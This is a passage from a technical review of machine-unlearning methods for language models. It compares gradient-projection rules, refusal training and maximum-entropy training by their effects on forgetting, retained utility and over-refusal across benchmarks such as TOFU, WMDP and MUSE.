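minimise the forget loss, subject to retain loss ≤ ε, where ε = (1 + a) × the original retain loss

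Here *a* is the increase that the developer is willing to accept. Training works in two stages:

1. For a few passes through the data, the model trains on the forget loss plus λ times the retain loss, with λ fixed.
2. After that, every training step is followed by a change in λ of η × (retain loss − ε), with zero as the lowest value allowed. The constant η sets how quickly λ reacts.

Suppose the limit on the retain loss is 0.15 and η is 1. If the retain loss is 0.25, λ rises by 0.10 per step and retention gets more weight. If the retain loss is 0.12, λ falls by 0.03 per step. If λ reaches zero, the model trains only on forgetting.

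The retain loss can exceed the limit until λ grows large enough to bring it back down. The theory linking this procedure to the original problem assumes convex losses, and Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold exactly for a real network's weights.

Results on TOFU's forget10 were mostly good. Model utility rose from 0.63 to 0.73 on Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 0.64 to 0.60 on Gemma-7B. Limiting the retain loss doesn't guarantee good answers, because unlearning on MUSE's news articles, described earlier, still removed knowledge that the model should have kept.

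The same limit could easily miss over-refusal. In the 20-token example, the leaked refusal added 0.15 to the average loss. That is a huge relative increase for memorised TOFU answers, whose loss starts near zero, but only 15% for ordinary text with an initial loss of 1.0, so a 20% tolerance would not catch the refusal there.

### Projecting the forget gradient

Another approach applies the limit to each training step. If a forget step would raise the retain loss, the method removes the part of the forget gradient that does so:

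new g_F = g_F − (g_F · g_R / ‖g_R‖²) × g_R, whenever g_F · g_R is negative

The new gradient is at right angles to the retain gradient, so a small step along it leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. It is the closest such gradient to the original forget gradient. The rule comes from PCGrad, a method for training one model on several tasks. PCGrad normally adjusts every task's gradient to protect the other tasks, but unlearning only requires adjusting the forget gradient.

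A retain gradient from one small batch is noisy, so *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a moving average of recent retain gradients and caps the length of the projected gradient. On forget05 with Llama-2-7B, adding GRU to gradient ascent (GA) raised the logarithm of forget quality from −16.93 to −3.52, a large improvement but still below the forget quality of 0.05 that TOFU counts as success.

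If the forget and retain gradients point in exactly opposite directions, projection removes the entire forget gradient. This happened at the output layer in the four-token example, where GA or ME training acted on a token that a retain answer shared. A developer probably wants this for a word like "The", but if projection removes the gradient for a whole batch, forgetting stops. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing a new batch of forget data in that case.

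Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, allow a small amount of harm instead. Their step follows g_F + λ·g_R, where

λ = max( 0, (−g_F · g_R − ε) / ‖g_R‖² )

With ε = 0, this is ordinary projection. A positive ε leaves mild conflicts uncorrected and lets forgetting continue even when the gradients are opposed. The formula also shows that projection is close to the method of Entesari and colleagues, since both amount to a retain weight that changes during training. Projection limits the rise in the retain loss at each step, while their method limits its overall level.

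Projection requires two separate gradients, which roughly doubles the main computation. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by adjusting λ according to how much the retain loss changed after the last step. On an image classifier, this cut running time by about a third compared with explicit projection and gave slightly better results. Their main experiments cover image classification and generation, so it is still unclear how well the shortcut works for language models.

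All of these methods need retain data, but Wang and colleagues also propose a variant, TRU, that doesn't. It splits the forget set into batches and fine-tunes the model to learn each batch better, producing a weight change for each. TRU adjusts each change so that reversing it does less harm to the rest of the forget set, then subtracts the average change from the original model. On forget05 with Llama-2-7B, utility fell from 0.63 before unlearning to 0.53 after TRU and 0.49 after NPO without retain data. Although the whole forget set has to be forgotten, protecting the rest of it when reversing each change may help because the forget answers share ordinary language that the model also needs elsewhere.

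### SAGO's sign rule

Projection protects the retain loss as a whole, but it can still move individual weights in the wrong direction. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, introduce a stricter rule called SAGO, which treats each weight separately:

- If the forget and retain gradients have the same sign, SAGO uses the forget gradient.
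- If they have opposite signs, it uses the retain gradient.

In a model with just two weights, a forget gradient of (4, −3) and a retain gradient of (1, 2) conflict because their dot product is −2. Adding them gives (5, −1). Projecting the forget gradient to remove the conflict and then adding the retain gradient gives (5.4, −0.2), whose second component still has the opposite sign to the retain gradient's. SAGO gives (4, 2), which matches the retain gradient's signs on both weights. The cosine with the retain gradient is 0.26 for plain addition, 0.41 for projection and 0.80 for SAGO. The cosine with the forget gradient is 0.90 for plain addition, 0.82 for projection and 0.45 for SAGO, so SAGO's extra protection comes with weaker forgetting per step.

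Xiao and colleagues measured the same cosines during real training, using GA with GD on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. These are averages over 100 steps:

| Rule | Forget and retain gradients | Final and forget gradients | Final and retain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| PCGrad | −0.52 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| SAGO | −0.35 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The last two columns follow the pattern of the example. The first column is harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues take SAGO's value as a sign that it reduces the underlying conflict, but PCGrad had the strongest conflict and still retained more than plain addition. The raw conflict therefore does not reliably predict the damage, which depends on how the update rule handles that conflict.

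SAGO doesn't always follow the retain gradient more closely than PCGrad when both losses have equal weight, although they argue that it does. With a retain gradient of (1, 1) and a forget gradient of (0.1, −0.2), the cosine between the update and the retain gradient is 0.99 for PCGrad and 0.77 for SAGO. SAGO drops the retain gradient wherever the signs agree, which turns the update away from the retain gradient when the forget gradient is small. This could matter late in ME training, when the forget gradient has shrunk.

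The clearest practical gain came on WMDP's biosecurity questions. Xiao and colleagues used SimNPO with GD to make Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, forget hazardous biology, with WikiText as the retain data and MMLU as the measure of general ability. They tried to match the amount of forgetting across methods before comparing retention.

| Rule | Accuracy on hazardous biology | MMLU accuracy | Share of original MMLU recovered |
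|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.4% | 59.8% | – |
| Plain addition | 26.1% | 26.7% | 44.6% |
| PCGrad | 28.7% | 56.4% | 94.0% |
| SAGO | 28.2% | 57.4% | 96.0% |

Xiao and colleagues report these shares, although the rounded accuracies give 94.3% for PCGrad. The shares overstate how much plain addition kept, because guessing on a four-option test already scores 25%. Plain addition kept only about 5% of the model's original advantage over guessing, while PCGrad kept 90% and SAGO 93%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from projection, and the sign rule adds one percentage point of accuracy.

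SAGO's advantage over PCGrad was larger on RWKU, where the retain questions concern people related to the forgotten ones. ROUGE on these neighbour questions (from 0 to 100) was 85.1 before unlearning. After unlearning with NPO and GD, it was 13.1 with plain addition, 28.4 with PCGrad and 41.7 with SAGO, so it fell by more than half even with SAGO. Gradient rules seem to protect general ability much better than knowledge close to the forget set.

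GRU computes one projection for the whole model, whereas Xiao and colleagues project each module (a block of weights) separately, so a conflict in one module doesn't alter the others. Projecting by module raised MMLU accuracy from 51.0% to 53.0% with GA and GD on the biosecurity task.

### Gradient rules and refusal training

These results don't show that gradient rules prevent over-refusal, because they come from untargeted forget losses. Xiao and colleagues tested PCGrad and SAGO with GA, NPO and SimNPO. Wang and colleagues used GA, a weighted version of GA, and NPO in their main experiments. Entesari and colleagues tested their limit with logit flattening, but they ran DPO only without it. Of the protections described so far, only the AP loss has results on refusal training for language models.

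Projection may not transfer well, because it can only remove harm that shows up in the retain gradient. In the four-token example, when the answers began with different tokens, the cosine with GD was −0.01 at the start of refusal training, so projection would remove almost nothing. The refusal would keep gaining probability until the conflict appeared in the retain gradient. Taking the retain gradient from the AP loss should help, because its cosine was −0.51 from the start. This combination would be fairly easy to test on TOFU.

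### Mixed prompts

People often ask several things at once, but most unlearning data has one question per prompt. Changing the training data can fix this problem, while better gradients may not. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, tested TOFU models on prompts that contain one forget question and one retain question, in both orders. Their separability score is the average quality of the retain answers minus the average quality of the forget answers, with a minimum of zero. A perfect model would score 1.

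ME training with GD scored 0.04 on forget01. When the prompt also contained a forget question, the model answered the retain question about as poorly as it answered a forget question. Refusal training with the AP loss scored 0.28, but this fell to 0.15 on the two larger tasks.

Refusal-trained models instead behaved differently depending on the order of the questions. They tended to answer the first question and refuse the second, whichever one they were supposed to refuse. When both were forget questions, they revealed the answer to the first more often than when it was asked alone. When both were retain questions, their answer to the second scored even lower than their answer to a forget question asked alone.

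Jeung and colleagues therefore train on mixed prompts directly, including both orders of each pair:

- **MP-ME** pushes predictions on the forget question and its answer toward uniform. On all other tokens, it keeps predictions close to the original model's with a KL loss.
- **MP-IDK** uses ordinary cross-entropy on both answers, after replacing the forget answer with a refusal.

On forget01, MP-ME raised separability to 0.176 and MP-IDK raised it to 0.550. MP-IDK's larger gain makes sense because the first token of the reply can no longer determine whether the model refuses. Refusal has to be determined separately for each question, which ties it more closely to what the question asks.

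MP-ME did well when the retain question came first and struggled when it came second. Jeung and colleagues suggest that the forget content may disturb what follows it. A mismatch between training and use may also contribute. In training, the retain answer follows the true forget answer, but in use it follows the model's own meaningless output. MP-IDK avoids this mismatch because a refusal comes before the retain answer in both training and use.

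Jeung and colleagues also tested 180 prompts with up to four questions of each kind. Most other methods answered nearly everything or rejected nearly everything, while both mixed-prompt methods still separated the two kinds. However, the mixed-prompt methods had slightly lower utility and forget efficacy on single questions than the best existing methods. A score of 0.550 also leaves a lot of room for improvement on a fairly ordinary kind of prompt.

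### Copying an instructed teacher

A model can also learn where to refuse from a copy of itself that has been given instructions. Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, use a frozen teacher whose prompt describes the intended behaviour, such as refusing questions about Harry Potter. The student sees only the question and learns to match the teacher's logits:

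loss = Σ over the teacher's top K tokens of d(student, teacher) + α × Σ over the student's top K tokens of d(student, teacher)

Here *d* measures the gap between the two models' logits for a token, and it grows quadratically when the gap is small and linearly when it is large. The first sum trains the student to match the teacher's output. The second lowers the student's logits for tokens that are still likely under the student but not under the teacher, such as those that begin the old answer.

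The second sum could also limit over-refusal, much as the AP loss does. If the student starts refusing a question that the teacher would answer, the refusal's first token rises into the student's top K, and the loss pulls that token's logit back toward the teacher's.

Zhong and colleagues combine this loss with new training data. They use a language model to write questions about topics just outside the forget set, such as *Fantastic Beasts* when the target is Harry Potter. They also include prefilling attacks, in which an attacker supplies a cooperative opening for the reply. All the data has the same question-and-answer format. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the cosines between the gradients of the different goals from 0.04–0.08 to strongly positive values. Some of the increase may come simply from every goal now teaching the same style of reply.

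The over-refusal test uses multiple-choice questions about neighbouring topics, with "I do not know" among the options. The next table shows results on the Harry Potter part of MUSE. The first two columns are ROUGE scores from 0 to 100, and the others are percentages. Three of the methods are earlier work: MOLLM and NGDiff edit gradients, MOLLM by projection, and DUET copies a teacher in one direction only.

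| Training | Harry Potter questions (lower is better) | General questions | Neighbouring topics | Successful prefilling attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 84.3 | 57.3 | 70.5 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.3 | 49.6 | 50.7 | 1.5 |
| MOLLM | 19.9 | 83.6 | 57.4 | 69.2 |
| NGDiff | 13.6 | 83.3 | 37.7 | 17.9 |
| DUET | 3.2 | 71.3 | 26.8 | 39.5 |
| Bidirectional distillation | 2.7 | 78.1 | 58.5 | 12.5 |

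Bidirectional distillation best balanced forgetting and retention. Refusal fine-tuning forgot more and resisted more attacks, but its ROUGE score on general questions fell by 35 points, even though its training data included correct answers to retain and neighbour questions. MOLLM retained nearly everything it was meant to keep, partly because it removed little overall.

The multiple-choice test probably understates over-refusal. Refusal fine-tuning lowered the score by only about seven points, despite the large drop on open general questions. Refusals do the most damage when the model has to begin its own answer, and choosing an option doesn't require that. Open questions about the neighbouring topics would be a harder test.

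The loss also seems to explain only a small part of the improvement. When Zhong and colleagues kept their data but replaced the bidirectional loss with DUET's, accuracy on neighbouring topics was still 57.6% and the attack success rate stayed at 12.5%, though ROUGE on general questions fell from 78.1 to 74.0. The choice of teacher mattered far more. A teacher given all the instructions in one prompt scored only 26.8% on neighbouring topics, as did DUET after copying it, while a teacher given only the relevant instruction for each question scored 58.5%.

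## The two approaches compared in experiments

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training and maximum-entropy (ME) training on invented authors, on a series of deletion requests and on real people. The method names below list the forget loss first and the retain loss second. IDK+AP is refusal training with the answer preservation loss, and ME+GD is ME training with ordinary retain training.

### Removing invented authors in one run

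The first experiment used TOFU and the chat version of Llama-2-7B that the benchmark's creators had fine-tuned on all 200 authors. Every method made five passes through the forget set in batches of 32, with the same peak learning rate. That comes to about 6 weight updates on forget01, 31 on forget05 and 62 on forget10. Each cell shows model utility (MU) and then forget efficacy (FE):

| Method | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
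|---|---|---|---|
| IDK+GD | 0.67 / 0.77 | 0.00 / 0.80 | 0.06 / 0.76 |
| IDK+AP | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.74 |
| DPO+GD | 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.00 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.80 |
| DPO+AP | 0.76 / 0.47 | 0.72 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.54 |
| GA+GD | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.00 / 0.88 | 0.56 / 0.93 |
| NPO+GD | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.77 |
| ME+GD | 0.73 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.95 |
| ME+KL | 0.51 / 0.96 | 0.62 / 0.97 | 0.64 / 0.97 |

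Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, measured the original model's utility at 0.76. Compared with that baseline, IDK+AP loses almost no utility on any task, and ME+GD loses at most 0.03. ME+GD has a much higher FE, so it looks clearly better.

With only two authors to forget, nearly every method keeps reasonable utility, and the methods differ mainly in how much they remove. Utility begins to collapse at forget05, but even among refusal-trained models, those that score zero there are not all damaged in the same way. After DPO+GD, about a quarter of the outputs on world facts still implied the right answer, while after IDK+GD none did.

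GA+GD's utility is 0.00 on forget05 but 0.56 on forget10, even though forget10 removes twice as many authors. This is probably because the forget10 run has more updates. Yuan and colleagues observed that utility falls early in a GA+GD run and partly recovers once forgetting has levelled off. When they doubled the number of passes on forget05, utility recovered there too, although it stayed well below ME+GD's.

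DPO+AP and ME+KL show the trade-offs described earlier, and neither improves on the pairings that Yuan and colleagues recommend.

### Scoring only the text

FE averages five scores. Three are computed from the model's output (ROUGE, cosine similarity and entailment), and the other two are probability and truth ratio. On forget05, ME+GD leads IDK+AP by 0.18 in FE. About 0.14 of that lead comes from the old answer's probability and about 0.05 from the truth ratio, while IDK+AP does slightly better on the three output-based scores.

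Leaving out probability and truth ratio gives a fairer picture of what a user would notice. The next table recalculates both aggregates from the remaining scores, which for MU also include token entropy:

| Task | Utility, IDK+AP | Utility, ME+GD | Forgetting, IDK+AP | Forgetting, ME+GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forget01 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| forget05 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| forget10 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

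ME+GD's large lead in forgetting disappears. A modest difference in utility remains, favouring refusal training when the model has to forget two authors and ME training when it has to forget 10 or 20.

Most of that difference comes from questions about the authors the model should remember. On forget01, 92% of IDK+AP's outputs followed from the true answer, compared with 63% of ME+GD's, so ME+GD got more of these answers wrong or added invented details. On forget05, ME+GD scored higher, with 82% compared with 65% for IDK+AP. Both methods still have a published MU of 0.75 on forget05 because IDK+AP does better on questions about real authors, where it gives the correct option a larger share of the probability (0.57 compared with 0.49) and has a higher truth ratio score.

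That is a weak reason to call the two methods equal. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), which tested unlearning on Llama-3.1-8B, criticises MU on similar grounds. It found that MU can exceed the original model's value without a matching improvement in the generated text, and it favours a utility score based on ROUGE.

After IDK+AP on forget05, the tokens of the old answers still have an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.02 after ME+GD. ME+GD's higher FE is good evidence that it suppresses the old answers more deeply, but it doesn't mean that IDK+AP leaks more in reply to an ordinary question.

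### Repeated deletion requests

A company would receive deletion requests over months or years, so Yuan and colleagues also removed TOFU's fictitious authors in stages. One series had ten requests of 1% each, another had ten of 5%, and a third had nine of 10%, which left only 10% of the data. At each stage, the retain set was everything not yet deleted. They also raised the weight on the ME loss from 0.1 to 1.0, which makes this a harder test of how ME training affects utility.

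ME+GD preserved the model's utility in all three series. With IDK+AP, utility was preserved in the 1% series but declined toward the end of the other two, and it was close to zero once 90% of the data had been unlearned.

In the 1% series, IDK+GD was the only older method whose utility never fell to nearly zero, even though removing the same 10% in one run left it with an MU of 0.06. NPO, by contrast, can remove 10% at once but fails within a few small requests. A method's result on a single large deletion is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle many small ones.

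IDK+AP lost ground only on general knowledge, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that the AP loss weakens as the retain set shrinks. This is plausible because the first 10% request leaves 3,600 question-answer pairs to keep, while the ninth leaves only 400. If training follows TOFU's limit of one retain example per forget example, five passes use 2,000 retain examples. These can all be different in the first round, but the ninth round uses each of the 400 remaining pairs five times. The recorded answers become very likely, so the AP loss has little left to correct, and nothing in the data covers general knowledge.

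Adding Alpaca examples prevented most of the decline, but it both enlarged the retain set and introduced general questions, so the cause is unclear. Adding more invented authors instead would show whether size alone is enough. This weakness is probably manageable for a general-purpose assistant, since its developer can find other text to train on.

Zare Zade and colleagues repeated the three series using GD as the retain loss for every older method. ME+GD was again fairly stable, with an average of MU and FE of about 0.70 in the 10% series. IDK+GD and NPO+GD started well in the 5% and 10% series and then deteriorated. Because they used GD throughout, they didn't retest IDK+AP, so the only evidence for its late decline is the original experiment.

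### Forgetting real people

The model learned about TOFU's fictitious writers in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas it learned facts about real people in its original training. For the third experiment, Yuan and colleagues chose 20 real people that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned a lot about and collected the model's answers to 20 questions about each. Another 40 people served as neighbours, whose facts the model was meant to retain. Half were used for retain training and half only for testing, so a good score required protection to carry over to people outside the retain data.

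The experiments also included five general tests. Three are multiple choice: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The others are TriviaQA, which consists of short factual questions, and the maths test GSM8K. The multiple-choice column below shows the average score on the first three.

| Method | Neighbour MU | FE | Multiple choice | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Average of all five |
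|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| IDK+GD | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| IDK+AP | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GA+GD | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| NPO+GD | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| ME+GD | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

IDK+GD and GA+GD damage different abilities. After IDK+GD, the model refuses nearly every question about the neighbours but solves maths problems about as well as before. After GA+GD, it still gives much of the correct wording when asked about the neighbours, but its maths score falls by almost two-thirds. Which method a developer would prefer therefore depends on whether they check only the general tests or only the neighbours.

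Refusal training scores about the same as GA+GD and ME+GD on the multiple-choice tests, which can miss over-refusal. But GSM8K requires written answers, so the model's high score after IDK+GD shows that refusals had not spread to every kind of prompt.

Most methods do badly on TriviaQA. Yuan and colleagues suspect that its short questions and answers resemble the forget set too closely. Only ME+GD nearly keeps the original score, and its lead on the general tests depends entirely on this result. Without TriviaQA, the average is 0.55 for IDK+GD and 0.54 for both ME+GD and IDK+AP.

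Probability also has a large effect on the neighbour scores. Recalculated from the output alone, neighbour utility is 0.80 before unlearning, 0.69 after ME+GD, 0.66 after IDK+AP and 0.64 after GA+GD. This reverses IDK+AP's small lead over ME+GD and brings GA+GD from far behind to almost level. But the maths results show that GA+GD did harm the model, so the collapse in probability was a useful sign of damage that was not apparent in the text about the neighbours. The output scores for forgetting are also almost equal for the two recommended methods, at 0.96 for ME+GD and 0.95 for IDK+AP.

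### Training fewer weights

The experiments described so far updated all the model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. At the rank of 8 that Yuan and colleagues used, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limits how far unlearning can change the model and greatly reduces the computing resources needed.

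These are the TOFU results with LoRA, again as MU and then FE:

| Method | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDK+GD | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.75 / 0.26 | 0.43 / 0.71 |
| IDK+AP | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.74 |
| DPO+GD | 0.69 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.55 | 0.73 / 0.40 |
| GA+GD | 0.50 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.43 | 0.57 / 0.91 |
| ME+GD | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.89 |

On forget05, LoRA raises the utility of IDK+GD from 0.00 to 0.75 but lowers FE from 0.80 to 0.26, which means the five forget-set scores still average 0.74. The model has mostly stopped refusing, both on questions it should answer and on those it should refuse. On forget10, with twice as many updates, FE recovers but utility drops to 0.43.

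The way Yuan and colleagues chose the learning rate may exaggerate this. They tried four rates and reported the results with the best balance between utility and forgetting. A model that keeps everything scores 0.75 on utility and 0.26 on forgetting, which is a higher average than the 0.00 and 0.80 of a model that refuses everything. Choosing by the average would therefore favour a rate at which refusal training has hardly begun. They conclude that LoRA protects utility and may slightly reduce forgetting in some cases, but "slightly" greatly understates the reduction for IDK+GD.

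IDK+AP and ME+GD give nearly the same results on forget05 with LoRA as with full training, which suggests that their advantage doesn't depend on updating every weight.

LoRA changed the results more for real people. IDK+GD still had a neighbour MU of 0.00, but its TriviaQA score rose from 0.25 to 0.46 and its average on the general tests reached 0.56, almost the original model's 0.57. IDK+AP also averaged 0.56, with a neighbour MU of 0.53, while ME+GD averaged 0.54, with a neighbour MU of 0.46. ME training no longer had an advantage on TriviaQA, where ME+GD scored 0.44 and IDK+AP scored 0.47.

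Another LoRA run, labelled only "GD", appears to be retain training without any forget loss. Its neighbour MU was 0.48, well below the original model's 0.61, and its FE was 0.36. If the run is retain training alone, most of ME+GD's drop in neighbour MU comes from fine-tuning on the retain data, and the ME loss adds only about 0.02 to that drop. A similar control with full training would be valuable, since papers usually compare an unlearned model only with the untouched original.

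### Reruns by other groups

Jeung and colleagues tested both recommended methods on the same Llama-2 model in 2025. They replaced cosine similarity, token entropy and entailment with a rating by a language model of how much of the true answer an output contained. They also gave the ME loss a weight of 1.0 and trained for either five or ten passes, whichever gave the better overall result. Zare Zade and colleagues stayed closer to the original metrics in 2026, but changed how FE combines them. The table shows MU and then FE:

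| Task | IDK+AP, 2025 | ME+GD, 2025 | IDK+AP, 2026 | ME+GD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forget01 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.72 / 0.97 | 0.76 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.75 |
| forget05 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.68 / 0.97 | 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.75 / 0.70 |
| forget10 | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.97 | 0.74 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.46 |
| Real people | – | – | 0.53 / 0.78 | 0.48 / 0.48 |

In the 2025 rerun, ME+GD leads on both measures in every task. Part of its lead in forgetting again comes from probability, but its text also rated better on forget05, where the judge gave IDK+AP's outputs an average of 0.12 for remaining information and ME+GD's outputs 0. IDK+AP leads on the mixed prompts described earlier.

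The 2026 rerun reproduces the original utility scores on TOFU to within 0.005, but it ranks IDK+AP above ME+GD for forgetting on forget10 and on real people. The ranking differs because Zare Zade and colleagues use a different formula for FE. They leave out cosine similarity and add token entropy, which penalizes repetitive gibberish. They also use a harmonic mean, which a single low score can pull down sharply. With the other four scores taken from Yuan and colleagues' forget10 run, a token entropy of about 0.15 would lower ME+GD's FE to 0.46. IDK+AP's FE is also pulled down, though less, because the model still gives the old answer a high probability.

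Token entropy doesn't measure whether information has leaked, so ME+GD's lower FE isn't evidence that it forgot less. The penalty is reasonable if the developer also wants readable replies. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on which fault the developer minds more.

The general tests in the 2026 rerun add little new evidence. The older methods' scores match those of Yuan and colleagues to the last digit, so they were probably copied from the earlier paper. The rerun also leaves out TriviaQA, the one test on which ME+GD had a clear advantage.

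*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, from November 2026, found much weaker forgetting with both approaches than the original experiment did. On forget05 with Llama-2-7B, ROUGE on the forget set was still 0.52 after refusal training and 0.50 after ME+GD, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 in the original experiment. Retain-set ROUGE was 0.87 and 0.85, so refusals had not spread to the retain set either. The smaller Phi-1.5B forgot even less, with forget-set ROUGE of 0.65 and 0.71. These runs can't rank the two methods, because the scores were too close and both methods removed too little. They do show that the over-refusal in the original experiment depends on training hard enough.

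A related comparison also found no consistent winner. On forget05, Zhai and colleagues tested DPO, which on TOFU usually trains the model to prefer a refusal, and PDU, which flattens logits while limiting the retain loss. With Llama-2-7B, DPO did better, with a forget quality of 0.55 and a utility of 0.55, against 0.002 and 0.51 for PDU. With the newer Llama-3.1-8B, PDU was slightly ahead, with 0.52 and 0.57 against 0.47 and 0.55. DPO's utility was far above the zero that Yuan and colleagues found, which also suggests that the training settings matter a lot.

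ME training did worst when the forget set was plain text. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* used ME+GD to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, with research papers and other documents from WMDP as the forget set and WikiText as the retain set. Refusal training couldn't be included because the documents contain no questions to refuse.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
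|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B before unlearning | 64.5% | 44.5% | 60.8% |
| Zephyr-7B after ME+GD | 26.4% | 27.3% | 32.2% |

Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, but the model also lost about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing on MMLU. The MMLU questions were a demanding test of nearby knowledge because they concentrated on subjects close to biology and cybersecurity. A likely cause of the drop is that the ME loss flattens every prediction in a document, and most of a research paper is ordinary scientific language. WikiText doesn't closely resemble that language, so it offers less protection than TOFU's retain set, which has the same format as the forget set. The good balance that ME+GD achieves on short questions and answers doesn't necessarily carry over to long documents.

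### Combining a refusal with weaker recall

The two approaches aren't mutually exclusive. Zare Zade and colleagues introduced a third forget loss, attention smoothing, and then combined it with IDK+AP.

Attention determines how much each earlier token influences a language model's current prediction. It computes a score for each earlier token and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. Attention smoothing divides the scores by a temperature above 1, which spreads the weights more evenly. Smoothing the attention in a frozen copy of the model makes the copy worse at recalling facts but does less harm to its grammar. On TOFU, the prediction loss rose far more sharply for words that carry facts than for words such as "is" and "the". Unlearning then trains the original model to match the copy's predictions on the forget set, with GD or KL as the retain loss.

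Like ME training, attention smoothing directly weakens the old answer's tokens, but its target is a less certain version of ordinary text instead of a uniform distribution. On forget10, attention smoothing with GD had an MU of 0.74 and an FE of 0.79 by the paper's formula, compared with 0.74 and 0.61 for IDK+AP. The combination reached 0.76 and 0.87.

This fits the pattern in the other experiments. IDK+AP produces a readable refusal but leaves the old answer's probability high, while smoothing lowers that probability, and the FE formula rewards both. The result covers only TOFU, and the paper reports no experiment combining IDK+AP with the ME loss instead of smoothing. A natural next experiment would add ME training on the old answer's tokens to IDK+AP. This would show whether the gain comes from attention smoothing in particular or from any loss that weakens the old answer while the model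 learns to refuse.

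## What users see and what stays in the model afterwards

Whether a readable reply matters more than a low probability for the old answer depends on what users see when they ask about unlearned information and on what someone could later extract from the model. Scores that reward both properties don't determine which is more important.

### From the recorded answer to meaningless text

Yuan and colleagues recorded an ME+GD model's answer to one forget10 question after each pass through the data. The question was about the occupations of the parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, a fictional author. A forget quality above 0.05 counts as success.

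| Pass | Forget quality | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹³ | The recorded answer, word for word |
| 2 | 0.29 | Pieces of English words and keyboard mashing run together |
| 3 | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Word pieces from several languages |
| 4 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹³ | Mostly Cyrillic letters and word pieces |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Letters and symbols from several scripts |

The output changes only once, from an answer to nonsense, between the first and second passes. Forget quality rises and then collapses, as the probability of the forget answers comes close to the retrained model's level around the second pass and then drops well below it. A developer who stopped training when forget quality was highest would therefore have a model that outputs nonsense, whereas a retrained model would answer fluently but often wrongly.

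The question still influences the nonsense output, since all four samples contain a fragment beginning with "occup". On the question about Takashi Nakamura's books, the ME model repeated a single Cyrillic letter, and a copy of the model with random weights repeated the Portuguese word "depois". ME training therefore came close to its own goal here. Repetition is also expected if the system always picks the most likely token, since even a nearly flat distribution has one token that is more likely than the rest.

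The NPO run that reached 0.92 may have leaked less than Yuan and colleagues suggest. Its ROUGE score of 0.42 is close to the reference model's score on forget10. In addition, 11 of the 40 outputs implied the true answer, but some of these may be lucky guesses. Singh and colleagues point out that many TOFU questions need only a yes or no. Measuring the reference model's entailment score would show how many correct guesses to expect by chance.

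### Refusals that spread to nearby questions

Refusals are readable, but they can appear on questions the model should answer. Singh and colleagues counted these unwanted refusals after JensUn training, which replaces forgotten answers with "No idea". Their forget set has 100 questions on five historical topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the 1883 Krakatoa eruption, the Cod Wars (fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain) and the Battle of Talas in Central Asia. They asked 400 retain questions about related events, each in ten wordings, which gave 4,000 answers.

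Of these answers, 3.4% were refusals and 0.8% were broken repetitions of refusal words, for a total of 4.2%. About 12% of the questions drew a refusal in at least one wording. The rates varied a lot by topic:

| Retain questions related to | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Space missions | 0.5% |
| Eruptions and earthquakes | 0.9% |
| The Salem witch trials | 2.8% |
| The Cod Wars | 9.0% |

Singh and colleagues give no rate for questions related to the Battle of Talas, but it would be about 8% if the five groups were equally large. The rates may differ partly because the model knows space missions better, so a refusal has to replace a more confident answer.

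The rates for new questions may be higher, because JensUn trained on these 400 questions. On 100 retain questions it hadn't trained on, accuracy fell only from 60% to 56%. But on RWKU, where the retain questions were about people outside the training data, accuracy fell from 61% to 42%. It isn't clear how much of that drop came from refusals.

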